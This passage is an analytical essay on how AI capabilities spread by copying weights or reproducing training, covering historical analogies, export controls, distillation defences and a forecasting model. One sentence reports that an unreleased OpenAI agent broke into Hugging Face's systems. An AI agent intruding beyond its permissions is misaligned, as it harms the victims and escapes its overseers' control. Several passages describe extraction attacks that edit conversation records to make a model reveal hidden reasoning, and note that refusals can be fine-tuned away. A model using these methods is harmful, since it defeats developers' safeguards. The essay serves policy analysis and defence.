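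Sometimes the builders had the opposite problem and took unnecessary care. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, was given the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

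This is a good model of reproduction from papers. A technical report on an AI model can also omit a detail that matters, such as how the team cleaned its data, and include others that don't. That is one reason followers still spend so much on experiments and researchers who change jobs carry valuable knowledge with them. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have done something but never enables anyone else to do it, a description that also fits the policy of closed AI laboratories.

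Reproducing a model's training is less like building a laser when the developer publishes everything, because training code carries out the training, while a circuit diagram only describes the laser. Olmo 3's developers released their code, data, checkpoints and logs, so another team doesn't have to guess at details the way laser builders had to guess where to put a capacitor. The team may still struggle to get the code working on different machines, but that is a much smaller problem. AI agents can also now watch training runs, so some of the remaining know-how may not need a person.

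In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a study published by the CIA, Michael Aaron Dennis argues that what counts as tacit knowledge in building nuclear weapons changes over time. A cheap computer can now do calculations that once occupied rooms full of people at Los Alamos. But Iraq's program acquired excellent equipment and still suffered from a lack of skilled staff, which shows the limits of buying such help.

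Trained weights don't fit neatly into the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy without meeting anyone. Tacit knowledge has to pass from person to person or be created again. Nobody can write down how Kimi K3 fixes a program, any more than a cyclist can write down how to balance, but the model's skill is stored in a file that anyone can copy perfectly. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line quoted in War on the Rocks. That holds for the know-how of the people who train models, but not for a model's skills, which can be copied along with its weights.

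### Fighter jets and ordinary products

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate, despite the internet and industrial espionage. It compares two rising powers, Germany and China. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a new kind of battleship armed mainly with big guns of a single size, in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service in less than three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter appeared in public around the beginning of 2011. *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft* (Cheung, 2011) predicted that it would need another five to ten years before it was ready for service. It entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli still didn't consider it the F-22's equal.

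Engines caused much of the trouble. In Gady's (2019) interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said that China had worked on jet engines for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why. Stolen designs often leave out how to make the materials or fit the parts together, and a tiny impurity in a turbine blade can destroy the aircraft.

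The fighter case resembles an attempt to catch up with the frontier of AI. In both, the leader keeps improving, the whole system has to work together, and money can't instantly buy experience. Like fighters, leading AI models have become more expensive and complicated to develop, so a follower trying to match the best current model may face the difficulties Gilli and Gilli describe.

The comparison with fighter aircraft fits a fixed AI capability much less well. An air force needs a fighter that can beat its rivals' current fighters, while someone who wants AI help with a particular task only needs a model good enough for that task. Aircraft also have to be far more reliable. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A model that usually fails at a task can still be useful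 to someone who is able to keep trying.

Ordinary products are a less dramatic example than bombs and fighters. The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarizes a study of 48 new chemicals, drugs, electronic products and machines. He and his colleagues asked companies what each product cost to develop and what it cost a competitor to imitate legally. On average, the imitator spent about 65% as much money as the original developer and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

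Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one in seven products, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the original company had experience that wasn't disclosed in its patents. Drugs were the clearest low-cost exception. Without patents, a competitor could often have worked out what was in a new drug and started making it quickly and cheaply.

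In Cottier's figures for GPT-3, Meta's total compute cost was about 12% of OpenAI's, far below Mansfield's average, while its project took 85% as long, slightly above Mansfield's average. Newer chips explain most of the cost saving but evidently did little to shorten the project. The comparison is rough because Mansfield's cost figures also include factories and marketing.

Mansfield's data is a sensible starting point for estimating what one established company needs to match another. It covers major firms, so it can't show what a university or a small startup would face. It also gives a single ratio for each product, although the cost of imitating an AI model depends heavily on when the imitator starts. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the 48 products, so the figures for those were the original companies' own estimates.

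### Encryption software

On June 5, 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that encrypts email. US law restricted exports of strong encryption much as it restricted exports of weapons. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), Zimmermann recalls sending the program to two friends, who put it on the internet, and having one of them mark a posting "US only". In the version of the announcement carried by LWN (2001), he adds that he hadn't realized the label was only advisory.

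PGP spread around the world anyway. Zimmermann (2021) says that by September 1992, 15 months after the first release, volunteers had helped him produce a much better version in ten foreign languages. The government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in early 1996. He thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. Much looser US export rules took effect in January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

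PGP closely resembles an open-weight release. The first copy abroad was as good as the original, nobody could recall it, and the developer's wishes about who should have it made little difference. But PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, so everyone who could download it could also use it, whereas most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it. PGP's users also got the source code, which let skilled volunteers improve the program. Open-weight models usually come without an equivalent of source code, and improving one can take a great deal of compute.

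Encryption also spread through reproduction. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) reports that in 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The mathematics was in published papers and a small team could turn it into a product, so export controls would have failed even if nobody had leaked or uploaded an American program.

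Encryption was cheap both to copy and to reproduce. A frontier AI model is also cheap to copy, but very expensive to reproduce. Kapoor and Narayanan use the failure of encryption controls as a warning against restricting AI. That warning applies much more strongly to models that are already public than to models that only one or two companies can build.

### Leaked exploits

The National Security Agency had an exploit called EternalBlue, code that let an attacker take over Windows computers through a flaw in how they share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on April 14, 2017. Twenty-eight days later, a program called WannaCry used it to spread from machine to machine, locking files and demanding payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A more destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit 74 days after the leak.

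The exploit was available to everyone at once, so the 28 days were mostly the time it took somebody to build an attack around it. A leaked model would also need some work, such as fine-tuning or connecting it to other software, before people could do much harm or good with it. Four weeks is one data point from one kind of software, but it is a more realistic estimate of that delay than the hour or so it takes to download the files.

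The comparison doesn't hold for defense. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw on March 14, a month before the leak, and EternalBlue became less useful with every computer that installed it. After one flaw is fixed, an attacker can still use a general-purpose model to look for others. An exploit also needs almost no computing power, while running a large model against thousands of targets takes a lot.

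### When the design travels but production doesn't

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about 23 months later. Boeing had taken roughly as long to go from receiving the order for the first B-29 prototypes in 1940 to the first flight in 1942.

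Tupolev had complete, working aircraft to take apart, which is more than Khariton had for the bomb. He still had to find Soviet factories that could make every part. American aluminum sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimeters, so his engineers had to choose a substitute thickness for each piece without making the plane too weak or too heavy. They used Soviet engines and guns. The Soviet Union gained mostly certainty that the design would work, along with a reason to modernize many suppliers at once.

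The Tu-4 is closer to distillation than to stealing a model's weights, though people sometimes compare it with the latter. Stolen weights can be duplicated quickly by anyone with enough storage, but the Soviets had only the three captured bombers until their factories could build more. In distillation, a developer can study a finished model freely but still has to train its own. Tupolev's task was harder than that, because a student model can learn directly from its teacher's answers, while watching a B-29 fly doesn't show engineers how to build one.

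The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan shows the same gap between design and production. In the early 1970s, Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. After most of a decade of work, Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the early to mid-1980s.

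US officials said that Pakistan also received a complete bomb design from China, which had already tested it. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Pakistan still needed several years to make part of the design work.

Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Libya began buying parts, machines and documents for a bomb in the late 1990s, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in December 2003. The same network and much the same designs had helped Pakistan build a bomb. Pakistan also had a large group of engineers who spent years on the problem, while Libya had no such group.

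Similar cases in AI include the theft of documents about training, as in the case of the former Google engineer Ding, and a company downloading an open recipe when it has never trained a large model. A capable recipient saves time, while a weak one may gain almost nothing. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a company can rent chips and hire people who have used them, whereas Libya couldn't rent an enrichment plant.

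### Two common mistakes

Once a model's weights are public, the cost of running it is a much better guide to who will have it next than the cost of the original training run, which is almost irrelevant. People who find nuclear history persuasive sometimes apply its timelines to released models. They reason that because frontier AI takes enormous resources, and only a few countries managed to build a bomb in twenty years, dangerous capabilities will stay in a few hands for a long time. That could be right for a closed model, but it was wrong for Kimi K3 from the day its weights were released.

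The opposite mistake is to apply the timelines of file sharing to something nobody has released. LLaMA and PGP spread well beyond the people their developers had in mind because outsiders already had the files, so these cases don't show that every capability will be everywhere within weeks. The companies that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview got only a service, so they had no weights to pass on. Unless somebody steals the weights, other actors have to wait until a developer trains an equivalent model.

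Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this second mistake when they write that adversaries, especially nation-states, can match frontier capabilities within months. A few very capable developers can do this, but most countries could only download what those developers choose to publish.

The right historical comparison can also change suddenly. When Meta shared the weights of OPT-175B with approved researchers in May 2022, they could copy the model instead of training their own, so a historical case that described their situation well in April would have been badly misleading in June.

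### What a better comparison would need

A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate how a new one will turn out. A usable reference class for AI capabilities would need products that anyone with the file can copy perfectly, that are expensive to produce the first time, and that quickly become cheaper to reproduce independently. Bombs, bombers and fighters were expensive to produce first but impossible to copy perfectly, while PGP could be copied perfectly but took only one programmer to write. Neither group shows what happens when the cost of reproduction falls by a large factor every year.

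Human genome sequencing is a closer parallel than any of these. The publicly funded Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion and finished in 2003, and anyone could download the result for free. A private competitor, Celera, sold access to its own version for several years before making the data public, which is a little like selling access to a closed model. The cost of sequencing another genome from scratch fell from about $100 million in 2001 to roughly $1,000 in 2016. That is a drop of about 2.2× a year, well below Epoch AI's best guess of 14× a year for AI once hardware is included.

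Even this comparison has serious gaps. A genome sequence is a set of facts about nature, so a second team that does the work properly gets nearly the same answer as the first, whereas a second AI developer may get a model with quite different strengths. Reading a downloaded genome also takes very little computing power, and there was no steadily improving leading genome for others to try to match.

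## Which controls slow copying, and which slow reproduction?

A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightened a control on reproduction by making it harder for Chinese companies to rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also removed the export category for AI model weights, which was a control on copying. Removing the category changed little in practice, because the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule that created it.

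| Control | What it mainly slows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security for weights | Copying by theft or leak | Published weights, and training by other developers |
| Rules on release | Copying by download | Copies people already have, and releases in other countries |
| Chip export controls and limits on cloud access | Reproduction, and running copies on a large scale | Running a few copies, and training with fewer or domestic chips |
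| Distillation defenses | Reproduction with a teacher's help | Training without a teacher, or with a less protected one |

### Securing weights and restricting their release

In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, officials are to work with "willing private-sector companies" on ways to stop adversaries from stealing or replicating the models. The word "willing" suggests that companies can decline.

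Even perfect security protects a capability only until somebody publishes an equivalent model. In early December, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones, so stealing a three-month-old closed model would have given a thief little more general ability than downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro. Stealing an unreleased model would be worth much more. Theft can also help with reproduction, because a thief can see the closed model's token probabilities, which make it a better teacher for training another model.

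Restrictions on release are harder for the United States to impose because the strongest open-weight models come from China. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relays an Axios report that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that Kimi K3 revived the effort. The government had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, whose members can't receive controlled American technology without a license. It had also considered an executive order that would make US companies that use Chinese models liable for data leaks.

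*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October, the United States had not banned commercial use of these models or put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Two proposals in Congress were narrower. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would stop federal agencies from using or buying the models, or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot, or models substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning or distillation. If that section became law, Cursor probably couldn't sell the Pentagon a product that ran on Composer 2.

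Neither bill would do much to slow copying, since both restrict what the US government may use. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) objects to a full ban on similar grounds, arguing that it would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept access. Only a rule that binds the developer before it uploads the weights can prevent the first copy, and the US government can't order a company in Beijing to keep its weights private.

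The Chinese government has more power over these developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that it requires every public-facing AI service to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before deployment, and that companies had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025. But as they describe it, the requirement applies to services, and a company in Brazil that runs its own copy of K3 for its staff isn't offering a service to the Chinese public.

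### Chips and cloud access

Before November, renting chips in another country was an easy way around US export controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't import the chips. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate such access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

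The November rule works less directly, by controlling chips. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026). Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

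This limit restricts training a model more than running a copied one. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, so 750 of them could run about 23 copies, enough for a company's own staff but far too few for a popular service. At $2 per chip-hour, the low end of Hyperstack's price, the $5.6 million final training run for DeepSeek-V3 comes to 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months on 750 chips. That estimate excludes all the experiments, and V3 is two years old.

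A company could probably get around the limit more easily when running copies than when training, because separate copies don't have to communicate and can sit in unconnected data centers. Pretraining needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since Cursor spread its job for Composer 2 over three regions.

Some early evidence suggests that the restrictions matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, cites people familiar with the companies' plans. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source said the new rule could delay the release to the first quarter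 of 2027 or later.

These are predictions about a rule that was a week old, and a company running late has an obvious reason to blame Washington. Moonshot is also looking for European suppliers and plans to evaluate Chinese chips. Three days before the report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If Z.ai is right, better methods have already made up for some of the missing chips.

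The United States restricts chip exports to China, but it also approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology expected to help Chinese companies develop better frontier models. The Chinese government then discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 so that they would buy Chinese chips instead, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Chinese government has therefore caused part of China's shortage of good chips.

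### Defenses against distillation

A distiller copies a model's behavior without taking its weights, so ordinary security doesn't stop the copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their conversations with the company's models until the models reproduced reasoning that OpenAI meant to hide. The operators didn't break the company's encryption or get into a database.

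The White House's main statement on the subject is NSTM-4, a memorandum that its science office sent to the heads of federal agencies on April 23, 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to work with American AI companies to identify it (PBS News, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). The White House's plans also included best practices for countering distillation campaigns and possible steps to hold foreign actors accountable (Defense One, 2026). In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS asked the White House to specify which legal powers it would use.

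The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would answer part of that question. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would require an assessment of these campaigns, publicly list those responsible, and authorize sanctions and placement on the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April. It had not become law by July, when *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) called for changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research.

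FDD Action argues that the U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would close a loophole in the chip controls, since a company that distills an American model needs less training of its own. That is a good reason to consider the bill and the chip controls together. But the bill's stated purpose is to protect "closed-source" American models. A developer could still learn from an open-weight model that somebody else had distilled from a closed one.

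The companies have moved faster than the government. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) describes the methods. Distillers had been editing the record of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic prevents such edits on its newest models for customers who opened accounts after August 31. A classifier, a separate model that screens requests, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning and wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic has also started charging for blocked requests and has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

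When a distiller collects 99% less data, the student model's capability falls by less than 99%. In Anthropic's tests, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. The defenses would therefore weaken a distiller's model, but a distiller that can still get summaries may end up with a useful one.

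OpenAI described its defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. In its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Radar Digital. A distiller using the same methods would need about 270 times as many attempts to collect the same amount of reasoning from GPT-6.2 Astra.

Distillers can also switch to another provider's models. Moonshot has started using Google and Meta models now that OpenAI and Anthropic have blocked it, according to a Reuters report described in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had warned in October that this would happen unless other providers adopted similar defenses. Those providers have a financial reason not to, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave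 up meaningful revenue by turning away requests for trillions of tokens.

Still, the defenses seem to slow some developers. One of Reuters's sources said they were part of the reason GLM-5.5 was delayed. At most, perfect defenses would add back the time that distillation saves. If distillation cuts the cost three- to sixfold, that is roughly six months to a year and a half for a follower with a fixed budget.

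### RAND's model of a weakening control

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models how falling costs affect controls. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and the gap widens between their number and the number the authorities are willing to allow. Enforcement then takes more work every year, even if the policy stays the same.

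The authorities' control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once. Sytsma finds that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. He expects export controls and cloud rules to delay the spread of a capability but not to contain it permanently.

The formula for the time that distillation saves also gives a rough estimate of how long a control delays reproduction. If costs fall g-fold a year, multiplying the cost of reproduction by M delays an actor with a fixed budget by ln(M) ÷ ln(g) years. Doubling the cost causes a delay of about seven and a half months when costs fall threefold a year, and less than four months when they fall tenfold. Even a tenfold increase in cost causes a delay of only 2.1 years in the first case and one year in the second. Raising the cost also affects only the actors who were close to being able to justify it. A government that values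 a capability at $10 billion won't give up because the price rose from $100 million to $200 million.

Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Suppose ten actors would pay $100 million for a capability, a hundred would pay $10 million and a thousand would pay $1 million. If the cost starts at $100 million and falls tenfold each year, an agency that watches each actor separately has ten to watch at first and a thousand two years later. If the agency instead watches a few chip suppliers, its workload stays about the same, as long as the actors still need chips that only those suppliers sell.

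The cost of reproducing a model's training falls steadily, while the cost of copying a model drops all at once when its developer publishes the weights. Chip controls can do little to limit that drop for someone who needs only one copy.

Sytsma advises spending the time on the other inputs an actor needs to turn a capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread.

### Nonproliferation or adaptation

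Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely. Toner describes their plan as having three parts: tracking advanced chips to restrict their spread, securing the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack. The case for the plan is that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, and enough people want to carry one out that somebody will try.

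These controls affect different ways of getting AI capabilities, and a terrorist group is likely to use only some of them. It won't train a frontier model, so restricting chips mostly affects it indirectly, by reducing the number of developers who might publish a model it can download. Securing weights stops it from getting a stolen copy. Safeguards work fairly well when a model is offered as a service, but anyone with the weights can usually fine-tune away its refusals.

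Toner accepts the danger but thinks indefinite nonproliferation is the wrong goal. Because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper, the authorities would have to watch more and more people and would still fail. She considers export controls useless for preventing someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement" (eight Nvidia B300s can run Kimi K3), but much more realistic for limiting how many companies can build the enormous clusters that train frontier models.

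Toner proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or forecasting the danger earlier. She therefore supports some of the same measures as Hendrycks and his co-authors, to gain a year or two.

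The buffer may be too short. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, and hospitals and power companies don't replace old systems that quickly. WannaCry spread around the world in 2017, about two months after Microsoft released a fix. Toner admits that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast or if defenses are hard to put in place. A supporter of nonproliferation could fairly answer that stricter controls would be justified in those cases.

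People who favor open release worry more about dependence on a few suppliers. Their best example is from June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it was concerned that users could get around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, advertising it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5, but customers had learned that they could lose a service overnight, whereas a downloaded copy would have kept working.

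They also argue that denial has failed as a strategy, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of chip controls. They cite the growth of Chinese open-weight models from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But usage depends on which models customers choose, and they may choose an open model because it is cheap and many companies host it. It is weak evidence of whether chip controls made the models harder to train. The fairly constant lag since 2023 is better evidence, but the lag might have shrunk without the controls.

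Defenders can use open models too. According to the commentary on K3, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to respond when an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July. Toner replies to open-source advocates that showing controls to be harsh and ineffective doesn't address the underlying danger. If open models help defenders, that is a reason to use them during the buffer, but it doesn't show that defenders will be ready in time.

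Open release also faces an economic objection. An essay in Palladium argues that companies serving free weights can undercut the laboratories that pay for training, which could destroy the incentive to develop new models. K3's license protects Moonshot by requiring larger hosts to reach an agreement with it, but it doesn't protect OpenAI or Anthropic, which have to compete with the hosts.

Much of this disagreement comes from people thinking about different channels. People who say that controls can't work usually have a published model like K3 in mind, while those who say that they can are often thinking of a training run that only a few companies can afford, so both can be right. Similarly, Toner finds that when she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many want to delay open releases by a year or two, or to stop China from stealing frontier models, rather than permanent control over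 who has what.

There are still good reasons to disagree about the next release. Suppose a developer has trained a model that is six months ahead of every open-weight model and very good at hacking. Publishing it would give defenders up to six months less to fix their systems, while keeping it closed would leave its users dependent on a company that might cut them off. Which is worse depends on how likely a serious attack is and how well defenders would use the time. Measures such as DNA screening are easier to agree on, because they work whether an attacker downloaded a model, trained one or paid for a service.

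## How should a forecast combine the two channels?

An actor gains an AI capability on whichever of two dates comes first: the day it can run a copy of a model that has the capability, or the day it finishes training a match itself. As a formula:

access date = min(max(W, H), T)

W is the date when usable weights reach the actor, H is the date when the actor has hardware that can run them, and T is the date when it could finish training its own model. Running a copy requires both weights and hardware, so the earliest the actor can do it is the later of W and H.

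Weights can reach an actor through a release, a leak or a theft. For most actors, W depends on the fastest capable developer willing to publish. Their own money and skill hardly affect W but heavily affect T.

Research on diffusion often starts from T, as Sytsma's RAND model does. Pilz and colleagues describe three types of actor with different compute budgets, who reach the same capability at different times. They add that a leading developer can release its weights, which lets the others skip the investment. Such a release may well determine when the two types with smaller compute budgets get the capability.

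### An invented example

Suppose a closed model comes out today and three followers would match it after 4, 7 and 12 months (all numbers in this example are invented). Each follower would either publish its weights as soon as it matches the model or never publish them. The probabilities of publishing are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5, and the decisions are independent. A university already has chips that could run such a model, but would need 40 months to train one. An actor with a hundredth of the necessary budget would wait about that long if training costs fell fourfold a year.

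The chance that neither of the first two followers publishes is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the weights are public by month 7 with probability 0.72. The same method gives the other figures.

| The university gets the capability after | Probability | Chance that weights are public by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 months | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 40 months, by training its own model | 0.14 | 0.86 |

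mean wait = 0.60 × 4 + 0.12 × 7 + 0.14 × 12 + 0.14 × 40 ≈ 10.5 months

If nobody ever published, the university would wait the full 40 months.

The mean wait of 10.5 months is a poor summary because the university will most likely wait four months, and more than half of the mean comes from the 14% chance that no follower publishes. A forecast should therefore give the chance of access by several dates, as the table does.

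If the university could train its own model in 20 months instead of 40, its mean wait would fall to 7.7 months. If the fastest follower decided never to publish, the mean wait would rise to 20.3 months. With these numbers, one company's release policy affects the university's wait more than doubling the speed of its own project would.

The hardest input to estimate is probably the chance that a company will release a model's weights. When Krywko wrote about Kimi K3 on July 23, Moonshot had already said it planned to publish the weights by July 27, so a forecaster could reasonably have been very confident. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has only the company's record, which may not predict its next decision. Within about two years, Meta went from arguing for open models to withholding its best one.

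A theft shortens the wait only for the thief, unless the thief leaks the weights. Suppose an intelligence service in the same position as the university also has a 30% chance of stealing the original weights after two months. Its mean wait falls from 10.5 months to 8.0. If the service always posted the stolen weights online, the university's mean wait would fall to 8.0 months too.

### When one government decides for all three

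Now suppose all three followers are in one country, whose government has a 60% chance of allowing all the releases and otherwise allows none. The university waits 4 months with probability 0.6 and 40 months with probability 0.4, a mean of 18.4 months. The mean wait has risen by almost eight months, even though two of the followers are now more likely to publish than before. The slower followers are no longer a backup, because they publish only when the fastest one already has.

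In a milder and perhaps more realistic version, the companies decide independently, but there is a 20% chance that the government bans all releases. The mean is then 0.8 × 10.5 + 0.2 × 40, or about 16.4 months.

This matters because the strongest open-weight models come from China, so a decision by the Chinese government could stop several releases at once. A chip shortage could also delay all the Chinese developers together. A slow follower in another country can therefore matter more to the forecast than a fast one in the same country. If the third follower in the example were outside the government's control and still had an even chance of publishing, the mean would fall from 18.4 months to 12.8.

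### Adding hardware, distillation and fine-tuning

Suppose the university has no suitable chips and needs six months to get them. If it orders them as soon as the closed model appears, only the four-month case changes, and the mean rises from 10.5 to 11.7 months. If it waits for a release before ordering, every copying date becomes six months later and the mean rises to 15.7 months. For someone with only a home computer, H may never arrive for a model as large as K3. A forecast for that person should list the developers of small models instead.

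Distillation shortens the time followers take, but a forecaster who took the 4, 7 and 12 months from past lags has probably already included this effect, because some past followers trained on other models' outputs. Subtracting another two months from each would count the effect twice and cut the mean to 8.8. An estimate of distillation's effect is more useful for predicting what happens if conditions change. For example, if new defenses delay each follower by two months, the times become 6, 9 and 14 months and the mean rises to 12.2.

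The same double counting can affect T. Some estimates of how fast training costs fall, including MIRI's, already count distilled models. An observed lag also includes the time developers took to publish, so adding a separate publication delay would count that time twice.

After copying a model, an actor can make it more capable by fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning can also bring forward the date when the actor first reaches the required capability level. Suppose the university could raise an older open-weight model to that level with nine months of further training. It would then never wait longer than nine months, and its mean wait would fall to 5.8 months. Cursor's large gains from training Kimi K2.5 on programming make this plausible for a narrow skill, if the base model is good enough and the actor has the data. Broad abilities will usually require a new base model.

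### How AI 2027 handles theft

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. In February 2027, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2. The thieves take about 4% of the model from each of roughly 25 servers and finish in under two hours.

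DeepCent still has to get the stolen model running efficiently. By August, it has given Agent-2 more post-training but is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is two months behind and will have to train its own models from then on. Russia also steals algorithmic secrets from American companies but gets little use out of them because it has no comparable AI project.

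This treatment works well for theft, because one actor gets the weights, its hardware limits what it can do with them, and it doesn't gain the ability to build the next model.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement, gives the reasoning behind the date. Dean calls weights secure against a type of attacker if the company has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal them within two months. He expected leading American companies to reach that standard against criminal groups during 2026, but not against states. Among the security professionals he polled at workshops, there was strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

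Dean forecasts the theft of training methods separately, which is useful because stolen methods help with reproduction rather than copying. He thinks methods are much harder to protect than weights because an important part of a month's discoveries could fit in one kilobyte, while a model's weights take up about two terabytes. He calls this a millionfold difference, but the figures differ by a factor of two billion, which strengthens his argument.

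A single storyline can't show how likely a theft is, though. The scenario's tabletop exercise has been run more than 30 times, and *AI 2027* describes it as starting in April 2027, with the weights already stolen. That is a sensible way to study what happens after a theft, but it takes the copying date as given.

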